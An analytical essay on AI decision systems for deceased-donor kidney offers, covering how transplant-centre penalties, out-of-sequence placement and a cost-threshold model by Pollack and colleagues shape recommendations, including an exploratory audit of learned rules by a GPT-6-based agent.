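Suppose a kidney gives a patient eight years if it works and two if it fails early, while waiting gives her 6.5. At a centre where 10% of such kidneys fail early, accepting gives her 7.4 years on average. At a centre where 30% fail early, it gives her 6.2, so she should wait. If the surgeons at the second centre wrongly believe that their failure rate is 10%, only the fear of a citation stops them from accepting. A system that followed their values and beliefs but ignored the penalty would recommend a transplant that leaves her worse off on average. Ng suggests that centres with better records took the kidneys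 that threatened centres refused, which is consistent with the penalty sometimes working as regulators hoped.

But the developer can protect this patient without the penalty by putting the centre's real failure rate into the forecast. The system will then refuse the kidney at the poor centre and accept it at the good one. The penalty is cruder because it would also discourage a good centre that had merely been unlucky. A sensible test is whether refusing this kidney at this centre serves the regulators' purpose in introducing the measure. If Centre One's surgeons are right about the benefit to the patient, their refusal fails that test because it protects the centre's figures without making its surgery safer.

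The size of a penalty is also a poor guide to how much the public cares about its aim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A strong reward for a measurable task draws effort away from the others, so a weaker reward may be better. For example, a school may prefer to pay teachers a fixed salary because paying them by test scores would encourage them to teach to the test. Similarly, a regulator that can measure graft failures more easily than needless refusals might keep the penalty for failures small to avoid encouraging such refusals, even if it cared a great deal about preventing failures.

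Other public aims can't be met by a better forecast for one patient. IOTA's payments reflect an interest in using more donated kidneys, which benefits people at other centres too. A system designed only around the patient being offered the kidney would leave that interest out. If the developer thinks it should count, the reward needs a separate term for it, so that people can see and dispute its weight, which they can't do if it is mixed into the weight on donor age.

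### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate, rather than aim to satisfy anyone's preferences as such. Preferences are then evidence about those standards. They note that developers already train many chatbots this way, by having raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

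This changes the developer's problem, because the same record of refusals can have different uses in different roles.

| The system's role | A standard it might follow | What the centres' past answers are good for |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a surgeon on an offer | The patient's informed interest, given this centre's results | Clues about risks that the records omit |
| Helping an OPO place a kidney | Getting the kidney used, with fair treatment of everyone on the match run | Forecasting who will accept |
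| Helping a regulator review centres | Whether refusals serve patients | Finding refusals to investigate |

The proposal is persuasive for organ offers, but it moves much of the difficulty into the negotiation. Centres have staff to answer consultations, which most patients on dialysis lack. Most surveyed patients wanted reports of declined kidneys, but CMS dropped that plan after commenters objected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for unequal influence in the other direction, suggesting that for some judgements the people most exposed to the harm might have more say than the majority, or even a veto.

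### When the policy is vague or insincere

Some gaps in a policy are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts that leave a matter open so that someone with better information can settle it later. The OPTN's lack of a rule on which kidneys to accept seems to be such a gap, since the responsible doctor knows the patient and the rule-writers don't. A system that applied one national acceptance rule would override the choice to leave this decision to doctors.

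A decision system faces a harder choice when an institution doesn't seem to mean what it writes in its policy. In out-of-sequence placement, an OPO departs from the required order of the match run and offers the kidney to a centre that it thinks will accept. It often makes an "open offer", which lets the centre choose any of its own patients. In *Staying Compliant*, HRSA tells OPOs that no exception for faster placement is currently in force. Yet in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, up from 328 in 2020. The 2024 count was 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants. The typical OPO departure came at about the 466th place on the match run in 2020 and at the 29th by 2024.

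Yu and colleagues attribute the growth partly to regulators, who had begun to hold OPOs accountable for how many of their organs centres transplant. OPOs were therefore under pressure to place more organs but were forbidden to do so by skipping patients. A system that learned the policy from its text would never have skipped a patient, but one that learned it from what the authorities punished might have learned that skipping was acceptable, because there was little oversight. Oversight has since increased. In August 2025 the health department launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence placements to help it crack down on them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

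### The dispute over out-of-sequence placement

The argument for leaving the official order is that a kidney deteriorates while centres refuse it. *Fixing a Mismatch* defends the practice on moral grounds when OPOs use it properly. It also proposes giving older local patients priority for older kidneys, so that OPOs could place these kidneys quickly while following the official order.

The case against is mainly about who gets the kidneys. Yu and colleagues examined 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, the median time on it was 2.7 years for those who received the out-of-sequence kidney and 4.7 years for the others. Out-of-sequence recipients were also more likely to have private insurance (29.1% against 23.0%) and less likely to be Black (32.4% against 40.3%). Differences between donors can't explain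 these gaps, because each donor gave one kidney to each group.

These kidneys also weren't obviously hard to place. Centres had accepted the other kidney of the pair at a median position of 9, and survival after transplant didn't differ significantly between the two groups. However, right kidneys made up 58% of the out-of-sequence group, so anatomical differences within pairs may explain some of the decisions. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* reports that only 7% of the kidneys that OPOs placed by such routes had a KDPI above 85%.

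HRSA says the practice has not been shown to reduce waste. It notes that non-use rose along with out-of-sequence placement, and that OPOs with more of one tend to have more of the other. This is weak evidence, because an OPO with many hard-to-place kidneys would have high rates of both even if every departure from the sequence saved a kidney. The question is harder to settle without standardised data on why kidneys left the sequence, which Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) lacked in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, a study of transplants at the University of Wisconsin.

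A possible compromise is to let several centres evaluate a difficult kidney at the same time, with the final choice still following the match run. OPTN (2026) records a board discussion of this idea, and Ashlagi and Roth suggest something similar. They note that Britain already makes an open offer to all its centres after a few organ-related refusals, but Britain has 12 centres and the United States has more than 200. A formal fast route faces a more basic obstacle. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), the current system can't establish how long a kidney had been in cold storage when an OPO first offered it out of sequence, so nobody could audit a rule that depended on storage time.

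### A system that decides, defers or deviates

Pollack and colleagues built a system to recommend which kidneys should leave the sequence. It first estimates $p$, the chance that a centre will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 places on the match run. Keeping a kidney in sequence costs 1 if no centre accepts it by then. Taking it out of sequence costs $\beta$ if a centre would have accepted it in time, because the OPO has passed over patients unnecessarily. The expected costs are

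$$C_{\text{stay}} = 1-p, \qquad C_{\text{leave}} = \beta p$$

and leaving is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

Pollack and colleagues mainly use $\beta = 0.5$, which makes saving a kidney twice as important as keeping to the official order. The kidney should then leave the official order if its chance of early acceptance is below two-thirds. With $\beta = 2$, the threshold would be one-third. Someone who thought that OPOs should never break the order would set $\beta$ high enough to bring the threshold almost to zero. Much of the dispute over fairness therefore depends on the value of $\beta$, which the researchers had to choose.

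The formula also assumes that leaving the sequence saves every kidney that would not get an early acceptance. In practice it may save only a share $b$ of them. If the 1 in the cost rule stands for a saved kidney, the threshold becomes $b/(b+\beta)$. In the study's data, 58% of the kidneys still unplaced after the first 100 places ended up unused. Even if leaving the sequence saved all of those, the threshold would be 54% instead of 67%. If HRSA is right to doubt that the practice saves kidneys, the threshold should be lower still.

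The system estimates $p$ with two models that people can read, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. Each rule describes a kind of kidney. The researchers calculate how often centres accepted such kidneys early, with a 99% confidence interval. The model recommends staying in sequence if the whole interval is above two-thirds, and leaving if it is all below. Otherwise it abstains. For example, the interval for one kind of badly scarred kidney with a KDPI above 90.5% is 3% to 7%, so the tree recommends leaving. For kidneys with a much better KDPI but some scarring, the interval is 49% to 71%, so the tree abstains.

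Both models recommended the same action for 79.4% of the test kidneys, and only one made a recommendation for another 14.2%. The system resolves these cases, which make up 93.5% of the total. It defers the remaining 6.5%, either because both models abstained (1,043 kidneys) or because they disagreed (350). In practice a person would decide the deferred cases, but the study used a more complex model instead.

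Resolved cases aren't always resolved correctly. When both models agreed, their recommendation matched what later happened 85% of the time. When only one model made a recommendation, it was right about 57% of the time for the tree and 61% for the rule set. Some of these mismatches are inevitable under the cost rule, because a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance should leave the sequence, and that decision will look like a mistake 60% of the time.

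The system flagged 1,920 of the 2,738 unused kidneys with a KDPI below 85% (70.1%). It would also have taken out of sequence about 2,400 (17%) of the kidneys that centres accepted early. Patients near the top of the list would have lost their chance at those kidneys.

An organ procurement organization (OPO) can use a forecast of refusals whatever their cause. But if centres refuse organs because of performance measures, an OPO that departs from the ranked order adapts to those measures by passing over highly ranked patients, including some whose centres would have accepted the organ.

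It may also hide any later improvement. Pollack and colleagues excluded donors with recorded out-of-sequence placements from their data, because those match runs don't show what would have happened if the organs had been offered in order. If OPOs used the system widely, later versions would have fewer ordinary match runs from which to learn that centres had become more willing to accept offers.

### Auditing the learned rules

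Pollack and colleagues also asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to audit the 113 rules behind the system's recommendations against medical research. The agent chose 18 research papers, a monitoring report and a clinical guideline. It recommended keeping the action for 62 rules (decide), sending 43 to a physician (defer) and considering the opposite action for eight (deviate). The researchers describe the audit as exploratory. They had told the agent to give priority to rules that rejected kidneys for high creatinine, a sign of acute kidney injury, which is often reversible.

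Six of the eight proposed deviations concern acute kidney injury, and the other two concern scarring. In one case, two rules describe nearly identical kidneys on either side of a creatinine level of 1.675. Centres accepted early 68–76% of the kidneys below that level, but only 38–65% of those above it. The agent proposed keeping both kinds in sequence, citing studies in which transplanted kidneys with acute injury survived about as well as others.

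That may be right about the kidneys but still be bad advice to an OPO. For another of the eight rules, the interval for early acceptance runs from 7% to 32%. Even at 32%, the expected loss is 0.68 from staying in sequence and 0.16 from leaving it. Unless centres change their minds about these kidneys, keeping them in sequence will probably mean a long series of refusals. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that the deviation makes sense only if centres change their behaviour to match the research. An OPO placing a kidney tonight needs a forecast of what centres will do, which the audit replaces with a view of what they should do.

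Such an audit would usually miss a rule produced by performance measures, because centres penalised for early failure avoid the same features that medical studies warn about. The agent kept a rule that sends kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5% out of sequence, even when they have little scarring, because the KDPI was high. Fear of a bad report would produce the same rule. To tell whether the refusals behind it served patients, an auditor would have to compare transplanting these kidneys with continued waiting, not with transplanting better kidneys. The rule may do little harm in a system that looks for a willing centre, but it could do a lot of harm in one that advises surgeons to decline.

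The audit is more likely to succeed when centres avoid a feature that turns out to be fairly harmless, as may be the case with the creatinine rules. Even then, it can't establish whether the centres were afraid of the regulator or behind on the research.

Several rules apply only to kidneys recovered after 2019, or only to donors whose recorded state isn't California. Medical research can't justify these conditions, since neither a date nor a state border directly affects a kidney. They are therefore the most promising place to look for institutional causes, but the agent's published reasons for its verdicts on these rules concern creatinine and biopsy results. The date alone wouldn't identify the cause. The data leave out 2020 to 2022, so a split after 2019 separates the years before the end of the CMS outcomes requirement, the pandemic and the new allocation policy from the years after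 all three.

An audit for incentives would need information about the centres that refused, but the system's models use only facts about the donor and the kidney. If the data also included how close each centre was to a citation at the time of the offer, as Ng's data do, an auditor could check whether a rule described refusals at all centres or mainly at those close to the citation threshold.
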